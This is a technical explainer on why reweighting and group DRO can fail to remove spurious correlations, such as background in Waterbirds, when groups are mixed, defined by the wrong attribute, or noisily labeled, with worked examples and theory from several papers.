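# Why reweighting can fail to remove a spurious correlation when groups are imperfectly constructed

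## Spurious correlations, groups and reweighting

A spurious correlation is a pattern in training data that links a property of the input to the correct answer, even though that property doesn't determine the answer. For example, most photographs of cows show grass, so a program trained to recognise cows can label many photographs correctly by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Similarly, researchers train language models to detect contradictions between pairs of sentences, and the training pairs that contain words like "never" and "nobody" are so often contradictions that a model can rely on those words instead of the sentences' meaning.

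Reweighting is one family of remedies for spurious correlations. It gives more weight in training to examples that break the correlation, so that errors on them count more. This requires finding those examples. A person can label them or a second model can predict them, but either may put examples in the wrong groups.

### Waterbirds, and why a model learns the background

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) introduced the standard test case, an artificial image dataset called Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They made it by pasting birds from one set of photographs onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from all other birds, which are labeled landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear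 on the matching background. Background is therefore the *spurious attribute*, a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it.

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The correlation holds for 4,555 of the 4,795 images, which are called *bias-aligned*. The other 240, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, break it and are called *bias-conflicting*. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) defines the terms by whether a rule that uses only the spurious attribute would classify a sample correctly (bias-aligned) or not (bias-conflicting). Sagawa and colleagues give the total number of images and the size of the smallest cell, while *ExMap* (2024) and *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) list all four counts.

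Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). It looks for the model with the lowest average loss over all training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly the model does on image $x_i$ with label $y_i$. The 56 waterbirds on land contribute 1.2% of the terms in that average. A rule that uses only the background is right on 95% of the training set.

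A rule based on the bird would be right on all the training data, so the average alone doesn't explain why networks prefer the background. Part of the explanation is how quickly networks learn each attribute. Nam and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with the digit. A network trained to name the digit relied on colour instead, but when a network was trained to name the colour, the correlation did almost no harm. They conclude that a spurious attribute hurts only when it is easier to learn than the target attribute. When it is easier, the loss on bias-aligned samples drops quickly towards zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting samples first rises and only later starts to fall.

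By then the network can also fit the exceptions by memorising them. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, show this in a toy example. Each data point has one core feature that always goes with the class, one spurious feature that usually does, and 1,200 features of pure noise. The spurious feature has four times the scale of the core feature, so a model learns it faster. A model trained with ERM uses the spurious feature to separate the majority of each class, then fits the minority one by one using the noise, which is unique to each data point. It reaches zero training error while relying very little on the core feature. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trace the effect in very large models to a built-in bias towards solutions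 that memorise fewer examples. On Waterbirds, a model that uses the background has to memorise only 240 images.

This behavior is consistent with the training objective. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that regularized linear regression has a trade-off between reliance on the spurious feature and test loss, so some reliance can lower the loss on new data from the same distribution. The harm becomes visible when the exceptions are measured separately. *Worst-group accuracy* does this by measuring test accuracy on whichever combination of label and background the model handles worst. The Waterbirds test set has each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, so that even the rare combinations have enough images to measure.

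In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ERM. Its average accuracy was 97.3%, with each combination weighted by its share of the training data, and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Kumar's single run from 2026 gave a similar result for plain ERM, with 57.3% accuracy on the worst group, waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy depends on how long training runs and how the researcher picks the settings, so baselines differ between papers.

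### Weighting whole groups

A *group* is a subset of the data that a method weights as a unit. In the standard setup, each group is one combination of label and spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups. A *clean partition* is a division of the data in which every group contains exactly one such combination.

When the partition into groups is clean, the simplest remedy is resampling. Idrissi and colleagues describe two versions. Subsampling discards images from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest. For Waterbirds, this leaves 56 images in each group, 224 in all, and discards 95% of the data. The other version keeps every image but changes the sampling probabilities so that each training batch contains equal shares of the four groups on average. This amounts to giving each image a weight of $n/n_g$, where $n$ is the number of training images and $n_g$ is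 the size of the image's group. The weight is about 86 for a waterbird on land, 26 for a landbird on water, 4.5 for a waterbird on water and 1.4 for a landbird on land. Under both versions, landbirds and waterbirds have equal weight on each background, so a rule that uses only the background does no better than chance.

The groups need to be defined by both label and background, because balancing the two classes alone would not make the background less predictive. Within each class, 95% of the images have the matching background, so a rule that uses only the background stays 95% accurate however landbirds and waterbirds are weighted.

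Fixed weights have a weakness even when the groups are clean. They give each group an equal say in the average, but some groups are harder to fit than others, and an equal say doesn't produce equal losses. *Group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, goes after the worst loss directly. "Distributionally robust" means that the model should do well under the least favourable distribution in some set. Here the set contains every possible mixture of the groups. The least favourable mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, because no average of several numbers can exceed the largest of them. The objective is then

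$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

where $g_i$ is the group of example $i$. In the Waterbirds paper, Sagawa and colleagues worked out how to train a neural network on this objective. The algorithm keeps one weight $q_g$ per group and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random, each with the same chance, and draw an image from it.
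2. Compute the loss on that image and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the image, with the size of the adjustment in proportion to the group's new weight.

Suppose the step size is 0.01 and two groups start with equal weights, one with a loss that stays at 2 and the other with a loss that stays at 0.05. After a hundred draws from each, the first group has about seven times the weight of the second. If the model then improves on the first group until another group has a higher loss, weight starts to shift toward that other group. An earlier algorithm switched at every iteration to the group with the worst average loss, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings.

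They also add an optional correction for small groups. A network can memorize 56 images more easily than it can learn a general pattern from them, so the training loss on a small group understates the loss on new images from that group. The correction adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and $C$ is a constant that the researcher tunes. The addition is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land.

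For convex losses, which have no false minima, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed weighting exists under which the group DRO solution is also optimal. This equivalence no longer holds for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. The paper gives a counterexample with two data points, in which the larger of the two losses is 0.6 under the group DRO solution but 1.0 under the solution that any fixed weighting leads to. Both approaches stop helping if a network drives the loss on every training example to zero, because every group then has the same loss and changing the weights has no effect. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combine group DRO with strong regularization or stop training early.

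### Weighting single examples

Group DRO and group resampling both assume that someone has labeled the background of every training image. For Waterbirds this takes no extra work, since the people who made the dataset chose the backgrounds. For a collection of online comments, an annotator has to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions. Many correction methods still require such labels, including all but one of those compared in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026).

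The alternative is to use a model's mistakes to find the exceptions. If networks learn to use the background first, the images a network misclassifies early in training should mostly be those with misleading backgrounds.

Nam and colleagues turned this idea into Learning from Failure, which trains two networks side by side. The first, $f_B$, is biased on purpose. Its loss is the generalized cross-entropy

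$$\mathrm{GCE}(p,y)=\frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q}$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The useful property of this loss lies in its gradient, the quantity that determines how hard each example pulls on the network during training. The gradient equals that of ordinary cross-entropy times $p_y^{\,q}$. With $q=0.5$, the multiplier is 0.9 for an image that the network already classifies correctly with probability 0.81, and 0.2 for an image where that probability is 0.04. Easy examples pull harder and difficult ones fade, so whatever shortcut the network picks up first becomes more and more entrenched.

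The second network, $f_D$, trains on the same batches with ordinary cross-entropy (CE), but each example carries a "relative difficulty" weight:

$$\mathcal W(x)=\frac{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x),y)}{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x),y)+\mathrm{CE}(f_D(x),y)}$$

Suppose the biased network has a loss of 3 on an image of a waterbird in a forest and the second network has a loss of 1. The image gets a weight of 0.75. An image of a waterbird on a lake, with losses of 0.05 and 0.45 respectively, gets a weight of 0.1. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) classifies the method as "be different" supervision, since the only guidance the second network gets about the bias is to differ from the first.

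A method from the older literature on robust optimization does without the biased network. *CVaR DRO* takes its name from conditional value at risk, a quantity from finance. In place of the worst group it considers the worst subset of a given size, whatever that subset contains:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))\quad\text{with } w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1,\quad w_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n}$$

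The cap on each weight $w_i$ prevents the worst case from putting all the weight on a single image. The worst-case loss is then the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss. If $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, this average is at least as high as the worst group's loss, so reducing it also limits the worst group's loss. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, made the objective practical for large datasets by solving it within each small batch and computing the gradient from the batch's highest-loss examples. The batch version slightly underestimates the true objective, by an amount that shrinks as batches grow.

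The set of favoured examples changes during training because the losses change, but its size is fixed. At $\alpha=0.2$ on Waterbirds, it holds 959 images. The dataset has only 240 bias-conflicting images, so at least 719 of the 959, or about three quarters, must be bias-aligned.

Just Train Twice, from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, has become the usual reference point for this kind of method, and is the easiest to describe. One trains a first model with ERM, but only for $T$ epochs (passes through the data). One then runs it over the training set and collects every example that it misclassifies. This collection is the *error set* $E$. Next one builds a new training set in which each member of $E$ appears $\lambda$ times and everything else once, and trains a second model on it from scratch, again with ERM. In terms of the loss, the second model minimizes

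$$\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(\theta;(x,y))+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(\theta;(x,y))$$

With $\lambda=1$ this is plain ERM. $T$ has to be chosen carefully, because a first model that trains for too long fits the whole training set and leaves the error set empty, while one that stops too soon makes mistakes that have little to do with the background. For Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues chose $T=60$ and $\lambda=100$ by worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set with group labels, so the method avoids most of the group annotation but not all of it.

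The last formula assigns a weight to each example, but it uses only two distinct weights. Just Train Twice is therefore group weighting with two groups, and the first model's errors determine which group each example belongs to. These groups need not match the division between bias-conflicting and bias-aligned examples. Liu and colleagues report that the error set also includes waterbirds on water, which are bias-aligned.

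Later methods make *group inference*, the guessing of groups, more explicit, using a model's behaviour in place of an annotator. Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, start from an objective with two groups, bias-aligned and bias-conflicting, and approximate the probability that an example is bias-conflicting with the probability that a biased model disagrees with the example's label. *ExMap* clusters heatmaps of the image regions that drove a model's predictions. After training, Kumar blurs every image and splits each class by whether the prediction flips, on the theory that blurring is more likely to change a memorised answer than one that follows a general rule.

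### How groups go wrong

Whether a person or a model draws them, groups can fail to isolate the bias-conflicting samples in four ways.

Groups can mix sample types, so that extra weight for a group also lifts its bias-aligned members. Some mixtures are harmless. Han and colleagues' bias-conflicting group contains two combinations of label and background, yet on Waterbirds a weight of 19 on that group would make label and background independent. When no weighting of the groups can do this, as with the two whole classes earlier, the division is an *imperfect partition*. A single image can also be mixed, since some backgrounds show both shore and sea, but a hard label assigns it to only one of them. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) instead gives each image its own weight, and a waterbird against a mixed background gets more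 weight than one on open water.

Groups can also be based on the wrong attribute, so that even when the annotations are accurate, they don't record the feature the model uses. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) cites a medical case in which men and women differed in how often their images showed chest drains and ECG wires, and the model used those objects to predict disease. When the test data were balanced for the objects, performance was equal across the sexes. A team that had seen only the gap between men and women, and had grouped its training data by sex, would have been reweighting by a proxy for the drains and wires.

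Annotators also make mistakes, and even random errors can fill a small group with images from a much larger one. Suppose that 5% of the background labels in Waterbirds were wrong, at random. About 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water would move into the group "waterbirds on land", and about 53 of the 56 images that belong there would stay. About half of this group, which has the highest weight, would then be images that follow the spurious correlation.

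The last problem is specific to groups built from a model's errors, which can have several causes. A network may misclassify a picture because of the background, but also because the bird is hard to make out, its class is rare, or its label is wrong. Nam and colleagues note that networks learn examples with random labels late in training, as they do bias-conflicting ones. A high loss early in training therefore does not distinguish a waterbird in a forest from a landbird in a forest mislabelled as a waterbird. If both end up in the error set, Just Train Twice with $\lambda=100$ trains the second model on that wrong label a hundred times per epoch.

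## Theory: why no weighting of mixed groups removes the correlation

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, explain why mixed groups are a problem for reweighting in principle. They compare the data one would like to train on with the data that group weights can produce. If no choice of weights can produce the desired data, some of the spurious correlation stays in the training data, whether a researcher fixes the weights in advance or group DRO adjusts them during training.

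### The ideal distribution and the reach of group weights

Let $a$ be the spurious attribute, $y$ the label, and $p(x\mid y,a)$ the distribution of inputs with that combination, such as photographs of waterbirds on land. The *ideal distribution* $p_{\text{ideal}}$ mixes these distributions in equal shares. For Waterbirds, a quarter of the images would show each of the four combinations of bird and background, so the background would carry no information about the bird. Such data is usually unavailable. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a set of photographs of cows and camels on any background, including cows in deserts and camels in green pastures.

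Now suppose the training data come in $m$ groups with distributions $p_1,\dots,p_m$. A method that weights whole groups can only produce mixtures of them:

$$\mathcal Q=\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{g} q_g\,p_g\;:\; q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_g q_g=1\Big\}$$

This is the *uncertainty set* of group DRO, the set over which it takes the worst case. Resampling corresponds to one member of this set. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) explains that group DRO treats each group's distribution as fixed, so only the proportions $q_g$ can change.

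The coverage condition is that $p_{\text{ideal}}$ lies in $\mathcal Q$. A clean partition can meet it because its groups are the distributions $p(x\mid y,a)$, and weighting them equally gives the ideal mixture. The training data must include some images of every combination of $y$ and $a$, and the weights must be able to vary enough to become equal. Zhou and colleagues' version of group DRO caps each group's weight at $1/\alpha$ times its share of the training data. On Waterbirds with $\alpha=0.2$, this cap limits the 56 waterbirds on land to 5.8% of the total weight, while equal weighting would give them 25%.

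With an imperfect partition, the ideal distribution lies outside $\mathcal Q$ even without a cap.

### A two-group example

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a binary attribute $S$ and a binary label $Y$, each evenly split in the training data, and two groups of equal size. We can read $S$ as the background (0 for land, 1 for water) and $Y$ as the type of bird (0 for landbird, 1 for waterbird). Their table then gives the share of waterbirds among the images on each background.

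| $P(Y=1\mid S)$ | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Land ($S=0$) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Water ($S=1$) | 1 | 1/2 |

Group 1 contains all the waterbirds on land, and group 2 contains all the landbirds on water. Each group has one kind of exception to the correlation and many images that follow it.

In any mixture of the groups, the share of waterbirds among land images is a weighted average of 1/2 and 0, so it is at most 1/2. The share among water images is a weighted average of 1 and 1/2, so it is at least 1/2. If label and background were independent, the two shares would be equal, so both would be 1/2. Since both groups contain both backgrounds, the land share is 1/2 only if group 2 has zero weight, and the water share is 1/2 only if group 1 has zero weight. Both groups can't have zero weight, so no mixture makes label and background independent.

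The table doesn't determine how many images of each background a group contains. If each group has 400 images, half with land backgrounds and half with water, the counts are as follows.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Waterbird on land | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Landbird on water | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Waterbird on water | 200 | 100 | 300 |

Give group 2 the weight $q$ and group 1 the weight $1-q$. Half of the weighted data is on water whatever $q$ is, and

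$$P(Y=1)=\frac{3-2q}{4},\qquad P(S=1,Y=1)=\frac{2-q}{4}.$$

The covariance of background and label is therefore

$$\operatorname{Cov}(S,Y)=\frac{2-q}{4}-\frac12\cdot\frac{3-2q}{4}=\frac18.$$

The weight cancels, so no choice of $q$ changes the covariance at all. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

$$\rho(q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(3-2q)(1+2q)}}$$

This is 0.5 at equal weights and rises to about 0.58 when either group gets all the weight. The groups are the same size, so ERM already weights them equally, and no other group weighting does better in this example.

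One way to weaken the association between water and waterbirds is to give more weight to landbirds on water, which are all in group 2. But raising group 2's weight also adds two landbirds on land for each landbird on water, which strengthens the association between land and landbirds. It also takes weight away from group 1, the only source of waterbirds on land. Overall, the change adds equal amounts of landbirds to both backgrounds and removes equal amounts of waterbirds from both. The proportion of waterbirds among images with water backgrounds therefore stays 50 percentage points above the proportion among images with land backgrounds.

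Group DRO has a further difficulty here because the group losses give it no reason to shift weight. A rule that uses only the background is right on 300 of the 400 images in each of groups 1 and 2, so the worst group is no worse than the average. On clean groups, the same rule would be wrong on every waterbird on land and every landbird on water, and group DRO would immediately start to shift weight to those groups.

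Weighting individual examples can remove the correlation. If each of the 200 bias-conflicting images counts three times, every cell has a weight of 300 and the correlation is zero. Group weights cannot do this, because a waterbird on land needs three times the weight of a landbird on land in the same group. Zhou and colleagues therefore propose group-conditional DRO, which adds weights for examples within each group. An alternative is to drop the groups and take the worst case over all weightings of individual examples, up to a cap on each weight, as CVaR DRO does. This larger set includes the ideal distribution if the cap is loose enough, but it also includes many distributions that nobody expects to encounter, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the resulting objective can be too pessimistic or hard to optimize.

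### Whether changing weights during training helps

The argument also applies to group DRO, even though group DRO doesn't commit to a single weighting. Sagawa and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to a fixed weighting for convex losses. This equivalence fails for neural networks, but a weaker version holds. In *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, Słowik and Bottou (2021) prove that for any finite set of groups with differentiable losses, every local minimum of the worst-group loss is a stationary point of the average loss on some mixture of those groups. The gradient is zero at a stationary point, so ordinary gradient descent on that mixture would not move from that point. The result also holds when one subtracts a constant from each group's loss before taking the maximum, which covers the correction for small groups in the Waterbirds paper.

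A stationary point doesn't have to be a minimum. Słowik and Bottou construct a case where the group DRO solution is a local maximum of the mixture's loss, so gradient descent on the mixture would move away from it. They think this is unlikely in large networks, where the loss surface along the path of training is almost flat apart from a few directions that curve upwards. They also show that the usual group DRO algorithms fail to find such solutions, and conclude that in practice running one of these algorithms is not substantially different from training on a well-chosen mixture.

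*MixMax* (2024) obtains a stronger result by optimizing over functions instead of network parameters. For cross-entropy or squared loss over bounded functions, minimizing the loss on an optimal mixture of the data solves the DRO problem. In the two-group example, any group DRO solution therefore corresponds to some mixture, and every mixture has a covariance of 1/8.

### Mixed groups that still work

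Zhou and colleagues define the ideal distribution as one with equal shares for all combinations of $S$ and $Y$, but in their two-group example they ask only that $S$ and $Y$ be independent in the mixture. The earlier division of Waterbirds into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images meets only the second standard. A weight of 19 makes label and background independent, but landbirds still have about 77% of the total weight, so the division is imperfect under the definition. Independence is the more useful standard if the aim is to remove a correlation, but it is a little too weak alone, because a weighting that drops every waterbird makes the label constant, and a constant is independent of everything. A sensible standard requires independence with every combination still present.

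When each group contains a single label, we can check this requirement by comparing two ranges. Weighting the waterbird groups can move the share of water backgrounds among waterbirds anywhere between the lowest and highest share found in those groups, and the same is true for the landbird groups. Independence is possible when the two ranges overlap. If the groups are just the two classes, each range is a single point, 95% for waterbirds and 5% for landbirds, so no weighting can remove the correlation. If the partition is clean, both ranges run from 0 to 100%.

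Groups based on a stand-in for the spurious attribute fall between these extremes, and they can work surprisingly well. In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues tested such groups on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The model had to tell blond from dark hair, and gender was the spurious attribute. Instead of gender, they gave group DRO a label for whether the person wears lipstick, plus four irrelevant labels such as glasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the four original groups was 78.9%, against 86.7% with the gender labels and 37.8% for ERM. The lipstick groups mix men and women, but people with lipstick are presumably almost all women whatever their hair colour, and the groups without lipstick include men with either colour. The ranges should then overlap, so the coverage condition would predict the good result. More recently, *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias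 Mitigation* found that dividing data into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples works about as well as a clean partition.

A model's mistakes can also be used to build mixed groups that meet the condition. In *Predict then Interpolate*, Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2021) train a classifier on data from one environment, run it on data from another, and separate its correct predictions from its wrong ones. They prove that some mixture of the two sets removes the unstable correlation. In the extreme case, a classifier that used only the background would be right on all the bias-aligned images and wrong on all the bias-conflicting ones. With balanced classes, the correlation between label and background would be 1 in one set and −1 in the other, so an equal mixture would bring it to zero. In practice the right proportions are unknown, so they use group DRO on the two sets.

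The association runs in opposite directions in these two groups, so one can offset the other, whereas in Zhou and colleagues' table it runs in the same direction in both groups.

### Spurious features without any change in the labelling rule

Before considering groups, Zhou and colleagues ask why ERM would learn a spurious feature if every training label is correct. They assume *covariate shift*, meaning that the training data and the ideal data differ in how often each input $x$ appears, but $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in both for every input in the training data. For example, a picture of a cow is labeled "cow" in both, but pictures of cows in deserts are rare or absent in the training data.

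The analysis depends on a notion from statistics. Let $T(X)$ be whatever a model retains of the input. It is *sufficient* if nothing else in the input would help to predict the label, and *minimal* if it can be computed from any other sufficient summary, so that it contains nothing superfluous. Zhou and colleagues define the robust features $T_{\text{ideal}}$ as the minimal sufficient summary under the ideal distribution. A representation $T'$ contains spurious features if knowing the robust ones leaves some uncertainty about it:

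$$H_{\text{ideal}}(T'(X)\mid T_{\text{ideal}}(X))>0$$

Here $H$ is conditional entropy, which measures the uncertainty left in one variable once another is known. For example, knowing that a photograph shows a horse doesn't determine whether the horse is on a race track or a beach, so a representation that also records the location contains a spurious feature.

Their theorem concerns $T_{\text{train}}$, the minimal sufficient summary of the training data. Under covariate shift alone,

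$$H_{\text{train}}(T_{\text{train}}(X)\mid T_{\text{ideal}}(X))=0.$$

The proof first shows that the robust features are sufficient on the training inputs. Because $p(y\mid x)$ hasn't changed, they still capture everything that predicts the label there. Since $T_{\text{train}}$ is minimal, it must be a function of every sufficient summary, including the robust features.

However, the entropy is zero only under the training distribution. Suppose every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. A minimal summary needs one bit, and on every training image, whether there is grass is the same bit as whether there is a cow. The animal determines the background, as the theorem requires, but a model that has kept the grass bit fails on a cow in a desert.

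So the deciding factor is the *support*, the set of inputs that occur at all. If the training data and the ideal data have the same support, the summary learned from the training data is also minimal and sufficient under the ideal distribution, however skewed the frequencies are. If the training support is smaller, the summary can contain spurious features or lack robust ones.

Zhou and colleagues produced both failures in 2021 with a small recurrent network and an artificial task in which every label was correct. The input is a string of three to six chunks, each a few random letters between two integers. A chunk's value is its second integer minus its first, or zero if that is negative, and the answer is the last digit of the sum of these values. In one version, the final chunk's second integer was always larger than its first in training. The network got 99.9% on new strings of this kind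 but 14.7% when the final chunk broke the pattern, so it had not applied the full rule to that chunk. In the other version, every training string contained a chunk marked with a special run of letters, and that chunk's value always matched the answer. Accuracy was 100% with the marker and 10.3% without it, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

Waterbirds has images of all four combinations of bird and background, but its training set is finite, so the rule "go by the background, except on these 240 pictures" fits every label. A network that memorises the exceptions learns something close to this rule. Reweighting cannot fix this, because it changes how much each image counts without adding new images. If a combination is missing altogether, even a clean partition has no group to upweight.

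### What the argument leaves out

The coverage argument is about the weighted data, not the model trained on them. Coverage is neither necessary nor sufficient for that model to avoid relying on the background.

A model trained on mixed groups doesn't have to rely on the background, because a model that recognises every bird correctly has a loss near zero on every mixture of the groups, whether they are clean or mixed as in the table. The covariate-shift result is consistent with this, since with full support plain ERM would suffice without weights. This reliance arises because networks learn the background sooner and memorise the exceptions, and neither the theorem nor the two-group example accounts for the order in which a network learns. To connect ordinary training to minimal summaries, Zhou and colleagues have to assume a classifier flexible enough to represent any function, a particular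 relation between the model's summary and the distribution of inputs, and, based on earlier work, a tendency of deep networks to discard information. They describe the connection as approximate.

The argument is stronger when the robust feature is hard to read. Suppose the birds are so blurred that the best possible reading of the bird is right 70% of the time on either background. At equal group weights, three quarters of the birds on water are waterbirds. An image on water that looks like a landbird therefore still has a 56% chance of being a waterbird, so the best prediction follows the background. More data does not change this. The covariate shift assumption rules out this case, because here the right prediction for a given image depends on how common each combination of bird and background is.

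Changing the group weights doesn't remove the correlation either. The best prediction follows the bird on water only if group 2 has more than 60% of the weight, and on land only if it has less than 40%, so no weighting works on both backgrounds. Tripling the bias-conflicting images does work on both, and an image that looks like a landbird is then a landbird with a probability of 70% on either background.

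Coverage isn't sufficient because the ideal distribution may put much of its weight on very few images. Weighting the groups equally in a clean partition of Waterbirds puts a quarter of the total weight on 56 photographs, which a network can memorise. *Contextures* (2025) warns that reweighting and DRO overfit very easily. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) makes a stronger claim in its title.

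Researchers also disagree about how often groups like those in the table occur. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* calls Zhou and colleagues' groups "somewhat unrealistic", and an annotator would indeed need some bad luck to put all the waterbirds on land in one group and all the landbirds on water in the other. Zhou and colleagues had already argued that labels for the spurious attribute are expensive, and that people often have to use groups based on the source of the data or on automatic clustering. Such groups are not guaranteed to separate the exceptions, but weighting them may well get closer to the unbiased distribution than weighting the groups in the table does. The coverage condition doesn't measure how close they get, so a partition that can bring the correlation down to 0.02 fails it just as one stuck at 0.5 does. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* therefore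 replaces the yes-or-no condition with a distance, the smallest divergence from the unbiased distribution that weighting the groups can achieve.

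## Theory: random errors in group labels, and networks that fit every example

A research team can define its groups correctly, by label and background, and still sort some examples into the wrong group because annotators sometimes mark the wrong background. Better annotations help with this problem, but even when every annotation is right, a network that fits all its training examples can end up as nearly the same model whatever weights the groups had.

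### How a few errors fill a small group

*Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how random errors affect weighted training. In its model, each annotation of the spurious attribute is wrong with probability $p$, regardless of the image, and all class labels are correct. (Wrong class labels do a different kind of damage, which *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* tests by concentrating them in small groups.) The two classes are the same size. Each of the two bias-conflicting groups makes up a share $\pi_0$ of the data, and each bias-aligned group makes up $1/2-\pi_0$.

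After the errors, the share of images in each group that carries a bias-conflicting annotation is

$$\tilde\pi=(1-p)\,\pi_0+p\,(1/2-\pi_0)$$

The first term counts the images that belong in the group, and the second counts the bias-aligned images that errors have moved into it. A researcher who balances the four groups by these annotations gets data in which each bias-conflicting combination has the true share

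$$\pi_{\text{bal}}=\frac{\pi_0}{4}\left(\frac{1-p}{\tilde\pi}+\frac{p}{1/2-\tilde\pi}\right)$$

In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 photographs, 200 show waterbirds on land, 4,800 show waterbirds on water, 200 show landbirds on water, and 4,800 show landbirds on land. If 5% of the background labels in each group are wrong, the group labeled "waterbirds on land" loses 10 of its 200 images and gains 240 images of waterbirds on water. It now has 430 images, and only 190 of them belong there. Downsampling cuts the group labeled "waterbirds on water" to 430 images as well, about one of which shows a land background. With the landbirds balanced the same way, the data contain 1,720 images. About 191 of these show waterbirds on land, which is 11% instead of the intended 25%.

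| Error rate $p$ | Share after balancing, from 2% | Share after balancing, from 6.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.05 | 11.1% | 18.5% |
| 0.10 | 6.9% | 14.5% |
| 0.20 | 3.8% | 10.0% |
| 0.50 | 2% | 6.25% |

Labeling errors affect small groups most because the examples wrongly assigned to them come from a much larger group. With balanced classes, the correlation between label and background is one minus four times each small group's share in the table. For groups that start at 2%, balancing reduces the correlation from 0.92 to zero if there are no errors, but only to 0.56 if 5% of group labels are wrong. For groups that start at 6.25%, the same error rate leaves a correlation of 0.26.

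Equal weights are the usual choice, but they aren't always the best one here. By the overlap test from the previous section, some weighting of the noisy groups removes the correlation as long as $p\le 2\pi_0$, where the error rate is at most twice the share of bias-conflicting images within each class. If that share is 6.25%, the error rate can be as high as 12.5%. At an error rate of 5%, the right weighting gives the noisy bias-conflicting group about 68% of its class's weight instead of half, but calculating this requires knowing the error rate. If the share is 2%, the limit is 4%, so no weighting of the groups works at an error rate of 5%.

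Stromberg and colleagues' theorem also describes the accuracy of a linear classifier trained with squared loss on unlimited data. It assumes that each group is a cloud of points with the same symmetric shape, that the shift from landbirds to waterbirds is the same on both backgrounds, and that this shift is perpendicular to the shift between backgrounds after correcting for the clouds' shape. Under these assumptions, downsampling and upweighting produce the same classifier. If the bias-conflicting groups are smaller than the others, this classifier's worst-group accuracy falls smoothly as $p$ rises. It equals that of ERM at $p=1/2$, because the annotations are then coin flips and balancing the groups leaves the true proportions unchanged.

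The proof shows that training on the noisily balanced data amounts to ERM on data where each bias-conflicting group has the share $\pi=\pi_{\text{bal}}$. Let $D$ be the distance between the two classes on one background and $S$ the distance between the two backgrounds within one class, both in standard deviations. Worst-group accuracy is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{D^2-c\,S^2}{2\sqrt{D^2+c^2S^2}}\right),\qquad c=\frac{1-4\pi}{1+2\pi(1-2\pi)\,S^2}$$

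where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the clouds and $c$ measures how much the classifier relies on the background. For Gaussian clouds with $D=S=3$ and groups that start at 2%, the formula gives 93% without errors, 87% at an error rate of 5%, 82% at 10%, and 65% for ERM. In this example, 5% errors bring back more than half of the correlation but cost only about a fifth of the gain in accuracy.

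### Tests with injected errors

Stromberg and colleagues tested the prediction in 2024 with *last-layer retraining*, which trains a network with ERM, freezes everything except its final linear layer, and retrains that layer on other data. This setup is close to the theorem's linear classifier. They flipped a share of the spurious-attribute annotations in the retraining data but kept a separate set with correct annotations to choose the settings.

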